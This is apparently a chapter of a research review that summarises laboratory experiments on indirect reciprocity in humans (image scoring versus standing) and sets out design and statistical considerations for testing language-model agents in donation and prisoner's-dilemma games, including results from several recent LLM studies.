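| | Recipient's score visible | Recipient's score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor's score visible** | 74% helped | 69% helped |
| **Donor's score hidden** | 37% helped | 32% helped |

In Engelmann and Fischbacher's experiment, donors whose scores were visible to others helped twice as often as donors whose scores were hidden. Donors with hidden scores still helped recipients with better records more often, in all five sessions. Engelmann and Fischbacher call this pure indirect reciprocity, and to their knowledge it was the first clear laboratory evidence for it. Even when neither the donor's nor the recipient's score was visible, about a third of donors helped, so some of the helping did not depend on reputation.

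Donors gave less weight to the recipient's record when their own record was visible. In the study's statistical model, the effect of one more point on the recipient's score was 0.47 for donors with hidden scores and 0.31 for donors with visible ones. This makes sense under image scoring, because a donor who wants a good score has to help even people with bad records. An experimenter who makes everyone's record visible will therefore measure a high cooperation rate but a weaker effect of the recipient's reputation.

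Players seemed to understand the value of a good score. A score of 4 out of 5 was the most profitable in every session. Players with that score earned an average of 2.42 points a period, compared with 1.92 for those with a perfect score. The most common visible score was also 4, while the most common hidden score was 0.

Engelmann and Fischbacher then classified the 80 participants individually. Forty-three at least doubled their helping when their score was visible, and 20 of those helped only then. Thirty-nine responded clearly to the recipient's record. Twelve players, 15% of the total, helped only when their score was visible and did not clearly respond to the recipient's record. Leimar and Hammerstein had predicted that such players would invade a population of image scorers, which requires that they earn more. On the whole, they did. Players who strongly protected their own reputation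 and did not reciprocate earned 1.23 times the session average, while those who reciprocated without much concern for their own reputation earned 0.69 times the average.

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2004), in *Strategic investment in reputation*, found the same concern for reputation in a different game. Groups of six decided repeatedly whether to pay into a common pot. Each player had two pseudonyms, and only one of them carried over to a helping game in which a good reputation could earn them money. In all 20 groups, the players knew which pseudonym they were using, and they contributed much more under the one that carried over.

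### Letting donors ask why

The two experiments on self-protection could not show whether people use standing, because the scores did not record whom a player had refused. Engelmann and Fischbacher point out that their participants could not tell a punishment from an ordinary refusal. Later experimenters gave donors the option of finding out.

Ule, Schram and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect Punishment and Generosity towards Strangers*, had 140 people play for 100 rounds in groups of ten. Donors could pay 200 units to give the recipient 250, pay 50 to hurt the recipient, or do nothing. Being hurt cost the recipient 250 units in one version of the game and nothing in the other. Donors saw the recipient's last three decisions, and for a small fee they could also see what the recipient had seen when making them.

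People helped in 60.7% of decisions and rarely hurt anyone. Ule and colleagues looked for a single strategy that could explain each person's choices in the first 90 rounds, and found one for about nine in ten participants. The shares below are percentages of those participants, and the earnings are per round.

| Strategy | Share, gesture only | Share, real harm | Earnings, gesture only | Earnings, real harm |
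|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps those with a good image score | 50.0% | 39.5% | 14.27 | 14.80 |
| Helps those in good standing | 25.0% | 17.1% | 11.29 | 13.80 |
| Helps only to repair its own record | 7.7% | 10.5% | 17.55 | 14.23 |
| Never helps | 9.6% | 10.5% | 23.69 | 6.16 |
| Always helps | 7.7% | 9.2% | 4.79 | 7.51 |
| Image scoring, and hurts the unhelpful | 0% | 5.3% | none observed | −5.39 |
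| Standing, and hurts the unhelpful | 0% | 7.9% | none observed | 6.36 |

About twice as many people used image scoring as used standing, and those using standing earned slightly less despite using more information. The larger difference was among people who never helped. They earned the most when hurting was only a gesture, but less than people using either rule when hurting did real harm, even though donors chose to hurt in only 3.4% of decisions. Refusing to help had not been enough on its own to make selfishness unprofitable when helping cost 80% of the benefit it gave.

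Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, used the same costs and benefits without the option to hurt, and varied donors' access to the context of recipients' past decisions. Their 160 participants played 100 rounds in 16 groups of ten. Donors always saw the recipient's last three decisions, in random order. In six groups they could also see the context of one of those decisions for free, in six others they could see it for 5 points, and in the remaining four they could not see it.

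Participants asked about refusals in 62.5% of their questions when asking was free and 87.5% when it cost something. They asked most often when the recipient had a mixed record, and Swakman and colleagues think they used the answer as a tie-breaker. They tended to help a recipient who had refused a selfish person and to turn away one who had refused a helpful person. Learning whom a recipient had helped had a smaller effect.

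Of the 131 people whom Swakman and colleagues could classify, the largest group responded only to the recipient's acts, helping 4% of the time after three refusals and 81% after three favours. A substantial minority also responded to the context of those acts. All but one of them rewarded justified refusals, which is consistent with standing. The exception cared about whom the recipient had helped, which is closer to stern judging. On average, people cooperated more when information about the context was free (60%) than when it cost points (51%) or was unavailable (48%), but the differences could be due to chance.

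The effect of context, the strongest of these results, comes entirely from decisions in which donors chose to ask for it. People who already cared about justification were presumably more likely to ask, so the effect is larger than it would be if everyone were shown the same information.

### Why people seem to count

Many people rely on a simple tally even though standing works much better in theory. One possible reason is that they really judge others this way and do not care about excuses. In Engelmann and Fischbacher's experiment, donors whose own scores were hidden rewarded helpful people despite having nothing to gain, so some concern for others' conduct is genuine. But these donors saw only a tally, so they could not have taken excuses into account. Swakman and colleagues' experiment provides stronger evidence, because some people could have had the context for free and still did not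 use it.

Milinski prefers an explanation based on missing information. Standing depends on a chain of earlier refusals, and one gap in the chain leaves an observer unable to judge. An image score doesn't have this weakness, because missing a few of Petra's decisions hardly matters if her total is +15. Milinski suggests that standing failed too often in people's past for them to rely on it today. This could plausibly explain a habit, but the laboratory evidence for it is indirect. People ignored context when they had to remember it themselves, and more of them used it when a screen showed it.

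There is clearer evidence that the price of information matters. Judging from the numbers of decisions that Swakman and colleagues analysed, donors asked for information in roughly half of all decisions when it was free and a tenth when it cost 5 points, which was a fortieth of the cost of helping. If such a small fee puts most people off, much of what looks like image scoring is probably people not bothering to find out.

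The way experiments display information also pushes people towards counting a recipient's helpful and unhelpful acts. In most of these experiments, those acts were on the screen from the start, while their context was missing or took a click to see. When Bolton and colleagues showed a single act next to its context, the reputation gradient more than doubled. But donors in that experiment were still slow to excuse refusals, so the display cannot fully explain why people count.

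### More recent experiments

Marietta Leina (2024), in *Three essays on indirect reciprocity*, a doctoral thesis at the University of East Anglia, asks which reputation system works better when participants see its judgments, rather than which norm they would apply themselves. Her first experiment compared image scoring with Leimar and Hammerstein's version of standing. Image scoring produced more help overall, particularly when helping cost everyone the same. Standing was better at directing help to those who gave it. When costs differed between people, those with low costs formed cooperative "clubs".

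Standing was a simple good-or-bad label in that experiment but the image score was not, so the form of the score could have affected the result. Leina's second experiment compared a two-valued version of image scoring, Sugden's stricter version of standing, and a control without reputations. Sugden's version sustained reciprocal help best. Leina also rewarded participants for accurately predicting how often others would help, and found that these beliefs significantly affected how well the reputation systems worked.

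The findings above concern one donor and one recipient. Duca and Nax (2018), in *Groups and scores*, tested several ways of scoring people who contribute to a group, and cooperation declined steadily under all of them. The evidence that scoring supports cooperation is much weaker for groups than for pairs.

Taken together, the experiments suggest a mixture of image scoring and standing. Most people first consider what the recipient did. A minority also consider whether a refusal was justified, and that minority probably grows when this information is free and easy to read. There is less evidence that people disapprove of helping those with bad reputations, as stern judging requires, and it comes mainly from Bolton and colleagues. The 2001 result in favour of image scoring still holds for games in which players must remember the context themselves, but it no longer supports the general claim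 that people ignore justification.

### Design lessons for testing any agent

Researchers can only test whether people use standing or image scoring if enough recipients have refused somebody bad. In experiments with people, these recipients were rare unless the researchers planted a player who always refused. The test is easier with an agent that reads its information as text, because the researcher can write the records directly. For example, two recipients might each have helped three times and refused once, differing only in whether the person they refused was a known refuser. If the agent treats them alike, it is not using context in that situation.

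Researchers should test agents both with the context always displayed and with the context available only on request. The first condition shows whether an agent can use the context, and the second also shows whether the agent chooses to ask for it and what it asks about. Researchers should keep the two sets of results separate, because an agent that asks may already be inclined to act on the answer.

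Experiments also need a separate condition to test whether the donor is protecting its own reputation. In half the trials, the researcher can tell the donor that nobody will learn what it does. Any help that disappears in those trials was for the donor's own benefit, unlike help that still depends on the recipient's record. This only works if the donor believes the researcher, as with the group size in Seinen and Schram's experiment.

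Researchers need to compare cooperation rates with a baseline in which helpers have no information about the recipient. The cost of helping also has to leave room for those rates to vary. Engelmann and Fischbacher set the net gain from each act of help between Seinen and Schram's high and low levels, because the high level had led to so much helping that differences might have been hard to detect. If researchers use several costs, they have to measure the reputation gradient within each one, because pooling the costs nearly doubled the gradient in Bolton and colleagues' first-order condition.

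How others have just treated an agent can also distort the measurement. In Bolton and colleagues' high-cost sessions without information, 39% of donors helped if somebody had just helped them, compared with 12% if somebody had just refused them. These donors knew nothing about the recipient, so they were not responding to reputation. Experimenters who run long games with agents should record what each agent received before each decision, or reset the agent every time.

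Knowing the number of rounds may also affect people and language models differently. Bolton and colleagues announced that there would be 14 rounds, and people still cooperated, though in 10 of the 12 sessions they cooperated least in the last round. People rarely reason back from the end of a long game, but a language model that is told the number of rounds might.

Finally, an average response halfway between image scoring and standing could come from a population in which everyone wavers between the two norms or from one in which half the members follow each, and these populations may cooperate very differently. Each agent should therefore make enough decisions for researchers to classify it individually. Researchers should also fix the rules for excluding agents, including any that always or never help, before collecting data, because the result of the replication of the first experiment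 depended on such rules.

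## Building a helping game that isolates the effect of reputation

People in these experiments helped strangers for many reasons besides the stranger's record, such as the low cost of helping, generosity or a wish to look good. Language models may also recognize the game from their training data or give the same answer every time a researcher asks. A game isolates the effect of reputation only if its design removes or measures these other influences.

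### An early test with GPT-4

In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) gave adapted versions of laboratory experiments to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They asked it to imagine being a participant, reason step by step and then choose.

Leng and Yuan's upstream test has two pairs of players, A with B and A′ with B′. A and A′ start with 10 points each and can give some away, and the experimenter triples every gift. In the direct version, B can then return points to A. In the upstream version, B can give points only to A′, who has given B nothing. In both versions, GPT-4 played B and gave away half of what it had received. They attribute this to trust and fairness, but an agent that splits whatever it holds in half would do the same. A control in which B gets the points as a windfall would separate the two explanations.

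For the downstream test, Leng and Yuan copied Wedekind and Milinski's experiment with ten GPT-4 agents and six rounds. Recipients with an image score of 0 got help half the time, and those with higher scores got it more often. But the published curve appears to pool seven conditions with different costs and starting budgets. When helping costs little, nearly everyone helps, so nearly everyone has a high score and receives help. When it costs a lot, scores are low and help is rare. The pooled curve would therefore rise with image score even if agents ignored the scores.

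In a 2024 revision, Leng and Yuan tested eight models and varied the incentives, personas and temperature. Most of the models gave answers consistent with indirect reciprocity.

### What a donor can give, and at what price

In Zhu and colleagues' game, a donor either helps or refuses. Vallinder and Hughes let donors give any amount, and the recipient receives twice as much. A yes-or-no choice fits the theory, in which norms are rules for judging help and refusal. Letting donors choose an amount can reveal weaker preferences. An agent that gives 60% of its resources to generous recipients and 40% to stingy ones is discriminating, though it might help both in a yes-or-no game. But researchers then have to decide whether a gift of 10% is a small favour or a refusal.

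Resources also compound if players keep them between rounds. Vallinder and Hughes's agents start with 10 units and play 12 rounds. If every donor gives everything, the average agent ends with 30,720 units. If every donor gives half, the average is only 394. Final wealth therefore greatly exaggerates differences in generosity, so researchers should record the share given in each decision or give donors a fresh budget every time.

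The game needs a cost of helping at which reputation can change the donor's decision. In Leng and Yuan's game, the recipient always gained 4 francs. GPT-4 helped more than 90% of the time when helping cost the donor 1 or 2 francs, about half the time at 3 francs and rarely at 4. At 1 or 2 francs, a good reputation could hardly have raised the rate. The donor's budget also mattered. When helping cost 2 francs, agents with 13 francs nearly always helped, while those with 4 francs helped 60% of the time.

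Researchers can choose a suitable cost of helping by running a short pilot in which donors know nothing about the recipient. A cost at which the agent helps about half the time leaves room for reputation to raise or lower that rate. Researchers should then repeat the test at other values of b/c. When Vallinder and Hughes changed the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3, the overall pattern stayed the same for each of their three models.

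### Hiding the last round

Agents who know which round is last have a reason to refuse to donate in every round, so Vallinder and Hughes left the number of rounds out of their instructions. One strategy that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for their game still raised donations during the last 14% of rounds, although the agent had no way of knowing when those would be.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to sustain cooperation between AI agents. Its repeated games end by chance, so the agents never know during a round whether it is the last. After each round the game continues with probability δ, so it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or ten if δ = 0.9.

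Stating the probability also makes it possible to test whether agents help because they expect rewards. A future payoff that arrives only with probability δ is worth δ times as much, so Zhu and colleagues' condition for cooperation under a public record becomes δ ≥ c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, a self-interested agent might help when δ = 0.9 but has no reason to when δ = 0.1. If an agent helps equally often in both games, expected rewards probably aren't the reason.

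### Partners and turns

To exclude direct reciprocity, Vallinder and Hughes, like Zhu and colleagues, prevent any two agents from meeting twice and make every agent switch between donor and recipient each round.

These two rules limit the length of the game. Two agents that both start as donors will always be donors together, so they can never meet, and each agent can meet only half the population. Twelve agents can play only six rounds without repeating a pair, so the 12 rounds that Vallinder and Hughes describe would need 24 agents. Any repeat meetings probably did little harm, because donors saw a short chain of recent donations, not a list of their own past encounters.

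Alternating roles gives every agent the same number of turns as donor and recipient, but the agents that receive in the last round end up ahead. This matters if researchers select agents by wealth. Vallinder and Hughes run each game twice so that every agent is a last-round recipient once.

Researchers can run the game with a single agent if they write the recipient's record themselves and start a new conversation for each decision. The agent may still act as if the recipient could repay it, so the instructions should state that the two will never meet again.

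### The goal in the instructions

Vallinder and Hughes told agents to maximize their resources and said that the best-performing half would survive. Leng and Yuan gave no goal because they wanted to observe what they call the model's "factory settings". Help given under a maximizing goal is either a calculated investment or a departure from the instructions, while help given under neutral instructions shows what the model does by default. An agent deployed for a user will usually have a goal, so researchers should test both kinds of instructions and report the results separately.

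Even a small hint can change the results. In *SODE*, a test of social behaviour in language models, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) reminded agents that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total. In repeated games against a single opponent, the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more with generous opponents than with exploitative ones without the reminder, and 80 points more with it. The reminder did not help Llama-3.1-8B, a model that does not write out long reasoning. Personas are a bigger problem, because the behaviour of an agent told to be a loyal cooperator mostly shows whether it follows that instruction.

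### Six conditions and two measures

The basic experiment has six conditions. The recipient has a good record, a bad record or none that the donor can see, and in each case the donor is told either that others will learn of its choice or that nobody will. Jung and colleagues compare such conditions with two measures, the reputation gradient and the observability effect. The reputation gradient is the same comparison of good and bad recipients as in Bolton and colleagues' data. The observability effect is the cooperation rate when the choice is public minus the rate when it is anonymous.

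The condition without information divides the gradient into two parts. If an agent helps 80% of good recipients, 50% of bad ones and 70% of those it knows nothing about, the gradient is 0.30. Of that, 0.10 is extra help for a good record and 0.20 is help withheld because of a bad one.

This division depends on the baseline. Tewolde and colleagues found that all six recent models they tested defected throughout in one-shot social dilemmas with no mechanism to support cooperation. An agent that refuses every stranger can't treat bad recipients any worse, so its whole gradient between good and bad recipients has to come from rewarding the good ones. If an agent helps every stranger, its gradient can come only from refusing bad recipients.

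The made-up percentages below show why researchers need all six conditions.

| Agent | Anonymous: no record | Anonymous: good | Anonymous: bad | Public: no record | Public: good | Public: bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the recipient's record | 70 | 80 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 50 |
| Helps everybody | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Protects its own reputation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
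| Expects no future reward, and cares about nothing else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a researcher tested only public choices towards recipients with good reputations, the agent that responds to the record would look the least reciprocal of the first three.

### What else can look like indirect reciprocity

Some models help even without a reputational incentive. Zhu and colleagues tested models in a version of their game without gossip or a public record, where refusing to help is the only equilibrium. DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and Llama 4 Maverick never helped, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time, but GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time. If GPT-4o mini helped 50% of the time in a game with reputations, reputation could account for only 14 percentage points of that.

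A known last round usually reduces cooperation, but it can also create a false reputation gradient. Suppose donors ignore reputation, help 90% of the time in the first half of a game and 10% in the second half because the end is near. By the second half, many recipients have recently refused somebody, so more of them have bad records:

| | Good recipients | Helped | Bad recipients | Helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
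| First half | 80 | 72 | 20 | 18 |
| Second half | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| Whole game | 100 | 74 | 100 | 26 |

The gradient is 0.48 over the whole game but zero in each half. Researchers can avoid this discrepancy by assigning records at random in every round, or by comparing good and bad recipients within the same round.

A model might also recognize a known game and repeat the published answer. It may defect in a prisoner's dilemma because textbooks call that the rational choice, while in Wedekind and Milinski's experiment it may help players who have helped others because the students did. Leng and Yuan took their prompts from the original experiments' instructions with only minor changes, so GPT-4's training data may well have included descriptions of the games and their results.

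*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) separates memory from calculation by running each game in four versions. The first is the standard game. The second keeps the payoffs but changes the story and the names of the actions, and the third also changes the numbers. In the fourth, the payoffs reward the opposite of the result known from human experiments.

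The fourth version of a donation game could add 1 to the donor's payoff for helping instead of subtracting 1. An agent that follows the payoffs and has no information about the recipients should then help all of them. An agent that still refuses is probably relying on what it remembers about such games.

### Different words for the same game

People are sensitive to wording too. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) describes an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross in which the same prisoner's dilemma produced different cooperation rates under a community label and a market label. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested language models on realistic stories with and without explicit payoffs. Adding the payoffs made models choose the Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only its own choice, 7.7 percentage points more often on average in two games. When the researchers removed the story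 from 490 prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the vast majority of models defected.

Wording does not always matter this much. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reworded a game about contributing to a shared pool as a community project. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 93.5% of its tokens under the original wording and 94.0% under the new one. The researchers conclude that strategy matters more than phrasing. But the share of free riders among agents using OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 69.3% to 45.7%, so the conclusion is better supported for Llama than for o1-mini.

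Neutral wording makes the model less likely to recognize the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) favours a version in which the model chooses between yellow and blue, with no reference to game theory. But a story may be closer to what a deployed agent will encounter, so researchers should use several neutral wordings and several stories. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) tests standard, moralized and risk-focused wordings of one prisoner's dilemma, all with the same payoffs. It also varies whether the model sees past play as a table or a narrative, which raises the separate question of how to display a reputation.

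Researchers should also randomize the order of the options and decide beforehand what to do with unreadable replies. Counting them as refusals to help would make a model that formats its answers badly look selfish.

### What SODE measured

Jung and colleagues used the two measures to test five small models whose weights are public. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B are instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering.

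In each trial, the model played a single round against a stranger. It saw the stranger's recent choices and their image score, which ranged from −5 to +5 and was the sum of those choices (+1 for cooperating, −1 for defecting). Scores of +3 or more counted as high and −3 or less as low. Half the trials included a notice that the model's choice would change its public score and be visible to future opponents, and the other half included a notice that the choice was anonymous. There were 1,000 of these trials, plus ten anonymous control trials with no information about the opponent.

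| | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation gradient | 0.532 | 0.372 |
| Observability effect | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| Cooperation without information | 0.600 | 0.200 |

Both groups clearly cooperated more with high scorers. The other rows are less certain. Even if both instruction-tuned models answered every trial independently, the margin of error on their observability effect would be about 0.04 either way, so the effect could be zero. The baselines are based on even less data. If each model answered the ten controls once, the rates are 18 of 30 and 4 of 20, with 95% intervals of roughly 42% to 75% and 8% to 42%. These intervals are too wide to show how much of the gradient is reward and how much is punishment.

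The game is a prisoner's dilemma, not a donation game, and is labeled as a prisoner's dilemma in the prompt. Both players choose at the same time, earning 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Using this game affects what a gradient means.

When both players choose, an agent can use its opponent's record to predict the opponent's move. It may then cooperate with a high scorer because it expects cooperation and wants to match it, not because it wants to reward past conduct. In a donation game the recipient makes no choice, so the donor has no move to predict.

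Second, the payoff a player gives up by cooperating depends on the opponent's move. It is 2 against a cooperator (3 instead of 5) and 1 against a defector (0 instead of 1), whereas in a donation game it is always c. Defecting is therefore more tempting against an opponent with a good record. This may be why the reasoning models, when anonymous, sometimes defected more against opponents with a score of +5 than against those with +4. Jung and colleagues interpret this as exploiting trustworthy partners.

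The records themselves could also explain that dip. Adding +1s and −1s gives an even score after an even number of choices and an odd score after an odd number, so the histories behind +4 and +5 must have differed in length. A +4 may have been a perfect record of four choices. Researchers should keep the length of the record fixed while they vary its content.

A prisoner's dilemma can keep the cost of cooperating constant. Tewolde and colleagues' version pays each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating therefore always costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, as in a donation game played in both directions, but the forecasting problem remains.

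Another weakness of the observability test is that the prompt describes a single round while the public notice mentions future opponents. A model that takes the single-round description literally has no reason to care about its score. The notice also gives +1 for cooperation whoever the opponent is, which is image scoring. The results therefore show how models respond to being judged by that norm, and finding out which norm they follow themselves requires a different test.

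### How many answers count as evidence

Suppose an agent helps 80 of 100 good recipients and 50 of 100 bad ones. The gradient is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. If the 200 decisions are independent, its standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.064,

and the 95% interval is 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.064, or about 0.17 to 0.43. The agent almost certainly treats the two groups differently, but the size of the difference remains uncertain.

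Decisions by a language model are often not independent. The temperature setting controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, so the same prompt produces the same answer, apart from slight variation that Leng and Yuan note for GPT-4. Repeating the prompt therefore adds almost no information.

Suppose the 100 decisions in each group came from ten different prompts, with ten runs of each. If all ten runs of a prompt agree, there are only ten independent answers per group. If they agree partly, with a correlation ρ between runs of the same prompt, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1)ρ. Using the same approximation, which is rough for small samples:

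| Source of the 100 answers per group | Independent answers they are worth | 95% interval for the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 100 different prompts | 100 | 0.17 to 0.43 |
| 10 prompts, 10 runs each, ρ = 0.5 | 18 | 0.01 to 0.59 |
| 10 prompts, 10 identical runs each | 10 | −0.10 to 0.70 |

Temperature 0 can also exaggerate a preference. A model that would choose the word "help" with probability 51% for a good recipient and 49% for a bad one has a gradient of 0.02. At temperature 0, it always helps the first and always refuses the second, so its gradient appears to be 1. Leng and Yuan mostly used temperature 0 and checked their results at 0.3, while Jung and colleagues used 0.6 and Vallinder and Hughes used 0.8. The most relevant temperature is the one at which the agent will be used.

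A better design is to write many versions of the prompt, pair a good and a bad recipient within each version, and calculate one gradient per version. The spread of those gradients then includes the effect of wording. Researchers need about 36 independent decisions per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gradient of 0.30 above, but about 390 for a gradient of 0.10 around a cooperation rate of one half.

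Agents that play one another are not independent either, because one early refusal can affect all later play. Vallinder and Hughes ran each model five times, with 1,440 donations per run. This gives five independent observations per model of whether a society of agents learns to cooperate.

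## Choosing how to show agents a reputation

For a language model, a recipient's reputation is text in the prompt. The researcher's choice of what to include in that text limits which norms the agent could follow. The format can also change the agent's behaviour by itself, for example by making the prompt longer or by using words that praise or blame.

### One recipient in five formats

Mira has been a donor three times. She helped Oskar, then she helped Jun, and then she refused Petra, who had just refused Oskar. Now Mira needs help herself. A researcher could describe her to the donor in any of these ways:

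| Format | What the donor reads | What the donor cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Mira's reputation: bad | What Mira did, and by which norm somebody judged her |
| Score | Mira's score: +1 | How many decisions she made, in which order, and whom they affected |
| List of recent acts | Helped, helped, refused | Whom she helped or refused, and what those people had done |
| Chain of acts | Mira refused Petra. Before that, Petra refused Oskar. Before that, Oskar helped Jun. | That Mira had helped twice |
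| Written comment | Mira turned Petra away, but Petra had left Oskar without help. | What the writer left out, and whether the comment is true |

A researcher who shows agents a label has already applied an assessment norm. Image scoring and shunning label Mira bad for her last act, while simple standing and stern judging label her good. A donor who refuses everyone labelled "bad" is therefore following the researcher's norm. Labels let researchers test whether an agent acts on reputations, but not how it would assign them.

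With a score, the donor can follow image scoring by helping anyone above some threshold. It cannot follow standing, stern judging or shunning, because all three depend on whom the recipient helped or refused. A score of +1 could also belong to an agent that has helped once or to one that has helped 50 times and refused 49 times, so researchers should state the number of decisions as well. A list of acts shows that number and lets the donor give more weight to recent behaviour, but the donor still cannot tell whether a refusal was justified.

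The chain lets a donor judge Mira's latest act by any of the second-order norms. It doesn't include Mira's own earlier record, so the donor can't count her acts or apply a norm that depends on what her reputation was before she refused Petra.

A written comment can contain everything in the other formats, but it mixes facts with the writer's verdict. If the donor helps Mira after reading the comment above, it may have decided on its own that her refusal was excusable, or it may have followed the writer's opinion, implied by the word "but".

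### How long a chain has to be

Standing depends on a chain of earlier acts, so cutting the record short can change the verdict. Suppose Oskar had refused Jun. The donor assumes the last person named in the record is good, because it knows nothing about them.

| Acts shown | Person assumed to be good | Verdict on Mira |
|---|---|---|
| Mira refused Petra | Petra | Bad, because she refused someone good |
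| ...and Petra refused Oskar | Oskar | Good, because Petra is bad |
| ...and Oskar refused Jun | Jun | Bad, because Oskar is bad, which makes Petra's refusal justified and Petra good |

The verdict changes with every extra act until the chain reaches someone who helped. Simple standing judges a helper good whoever the recipient was, so earlier acts don't matter. If a share r of all acts are refusals and the acts in a chain are independent, n acts include at least one instance of help with probability 1 − rⁿ. With r = 0.3, this is 70% for one act, 91% for two and 97% for three. With r = 0.7, it is 30%, 51% and 66%. Short chains are therefore least reliable where refusals are common, which is also where there are the most refusals to excuse.

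Under stern judging, an agent that helps is not necessarily good, because helping a bad recipient is bad. Adding another act to the chain can reverse the judgment, no matter how long the chain already is.

### Shortening the chain from three steps to one

Vallinder and Hughes showed donors in their donor game a short chain of past donations. A donor might read that its recipient gave 60% of its resources to an earlier partner, that this partner had previously given 50% to a third agent, and that the third agent had given 50% before that. They kept the record short because the models they tried seemed unable to use a full history.

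Vallinder and Hughes then cut the chain to a single step, so donors saw only the recipient's last donation. Cooperation among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew less over successive generations than it had with three steps, and the already weak growth among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents disappeared. They suggest that the longer chain may allow more complex norms, or may simply show donors how generous the population is.

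The strategies that the agents wrote for themselves support the second explanation. One Claude agent planned to donate the average of the three donations in the chain, within limits of 10% and 70%. If the recipient gave 20% and the third donation was 50%, this agent donates 30% when the recipient's partner had given 20%, and 50% when the partner had given 80%. It therefore gives less to someone who was stingy with a stingy partner than to someone who was stingy with a generous one, which is the opposite of standing. Later Claude strategies put less weight on the earlier partners, but in the published examples a recipient whose partner was generous still receives more.

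A further control could separate the two explanations by keeping three steps but replacing the second and third with donations by agents who had never met the recipient. Donors would learn as much about the population as before, but nothing about whether the recipient's behaviour was justified. If cooperation still grew as much, the agents had not been using the context to judge recipients.

### Acts alone, and acts with their context

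In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues gave agents a much fuller record and compared this with repeated play against one partner. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They instructed every agent to maximize its own points and gave the actions neutral names such as A0 and A1.

The agents played four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2.
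- In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gets 2 points more and the other player gets 2 points less.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

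Under repeated play, an agent kept the same partner and saw the last three rounds. Under the reputation mechanism, it got a randomly chosen partner every round and saw that partner's last three rounds. The simpler version of the reputation record listed what happened in each of those rounds. The fuller version added the history of everyone the partner had met, and of everyone those players had met, within the same three rounds. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

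The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, from 0% if everybody defected to 100% if everybody cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, this equals the cooperation rate. In the trust game, it equals the share of investors who invested, because the partner's choice only affects how the two divide the money.

| Game | No record, one round | Repeated play with one partner | Changing partners, acts only | Changing partners, acts with context |
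|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| Public goods | 3% | 33% | 17% | 10% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 6% | 36% | 4% | 2% |
| Trust | 9% | 89% | 67% | 43% |
| Average | 7% | 59% | 32% | 23% |

Records of other encounters raised cooperation in three of the four games, but always by less than repeated play did. The real gap may be larger than measured. In Tewolde and colleagues' sample prompt, the agent is about to face its partner from the previous round, so some of the cooperation under changing partners could be direct reciprocity.

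In theory, both kinds of record can support full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that with an unlimited fuller record, a version of standing is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. With the simpler record, they prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium. Players cooperate because others threaten to defect against anyone whose record includes a defection, although carrying out that threat might not be in a player's interest. On average, the fuller record did worse than the simpler one, even though in theory it should work at least as well.

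### Does more information do harm?

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that information about earlier partners, or the way they put it into words, does more harm than good. They compare this with people's preference for simple rules about reputation. Their own additional runs of the prisoner's dilemma weaken the conclusion. In these they varied the number of past rounds shown and the probability that the game continued:

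| Rounds shown | Chance of continuing | Repeated play | Acts only | Acts with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 85% | 49% | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | 86% | 54% | 47% |
| 3 (main experiment) | 80% | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 32% | 41% |
| 4 | 80% | 85% | 42% | 41% |
| Average | | 83% | 44% | 44% |

Across the five settings, the two kinds of record led to the same cooperation rate. The evidence that context does harm therefore comes mainly from the trust and public goods games, which Tewolde and colleagues ran at only one setting.

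The layout could explain part of the harm there. In a two-player game with three rounds shown, the simpler record has 3 lines per player and the fuller one has 7, because each encounter includes another player's history. With four rounds, the fuller record would have 15. If the three-player public goods game uses the same layout, each encounter includes two histories, so the fuller record has 13 lines for three rounds and 40 for four. Many of these lines are repeats. In the sample prompt, a single defection by the partner appears four times, and a model that counts defections in the text could mistake it for several. But the trust game has only two players, like the prisoner's dilemma, so the layout can't fully explain the drop from 67% to 43%.

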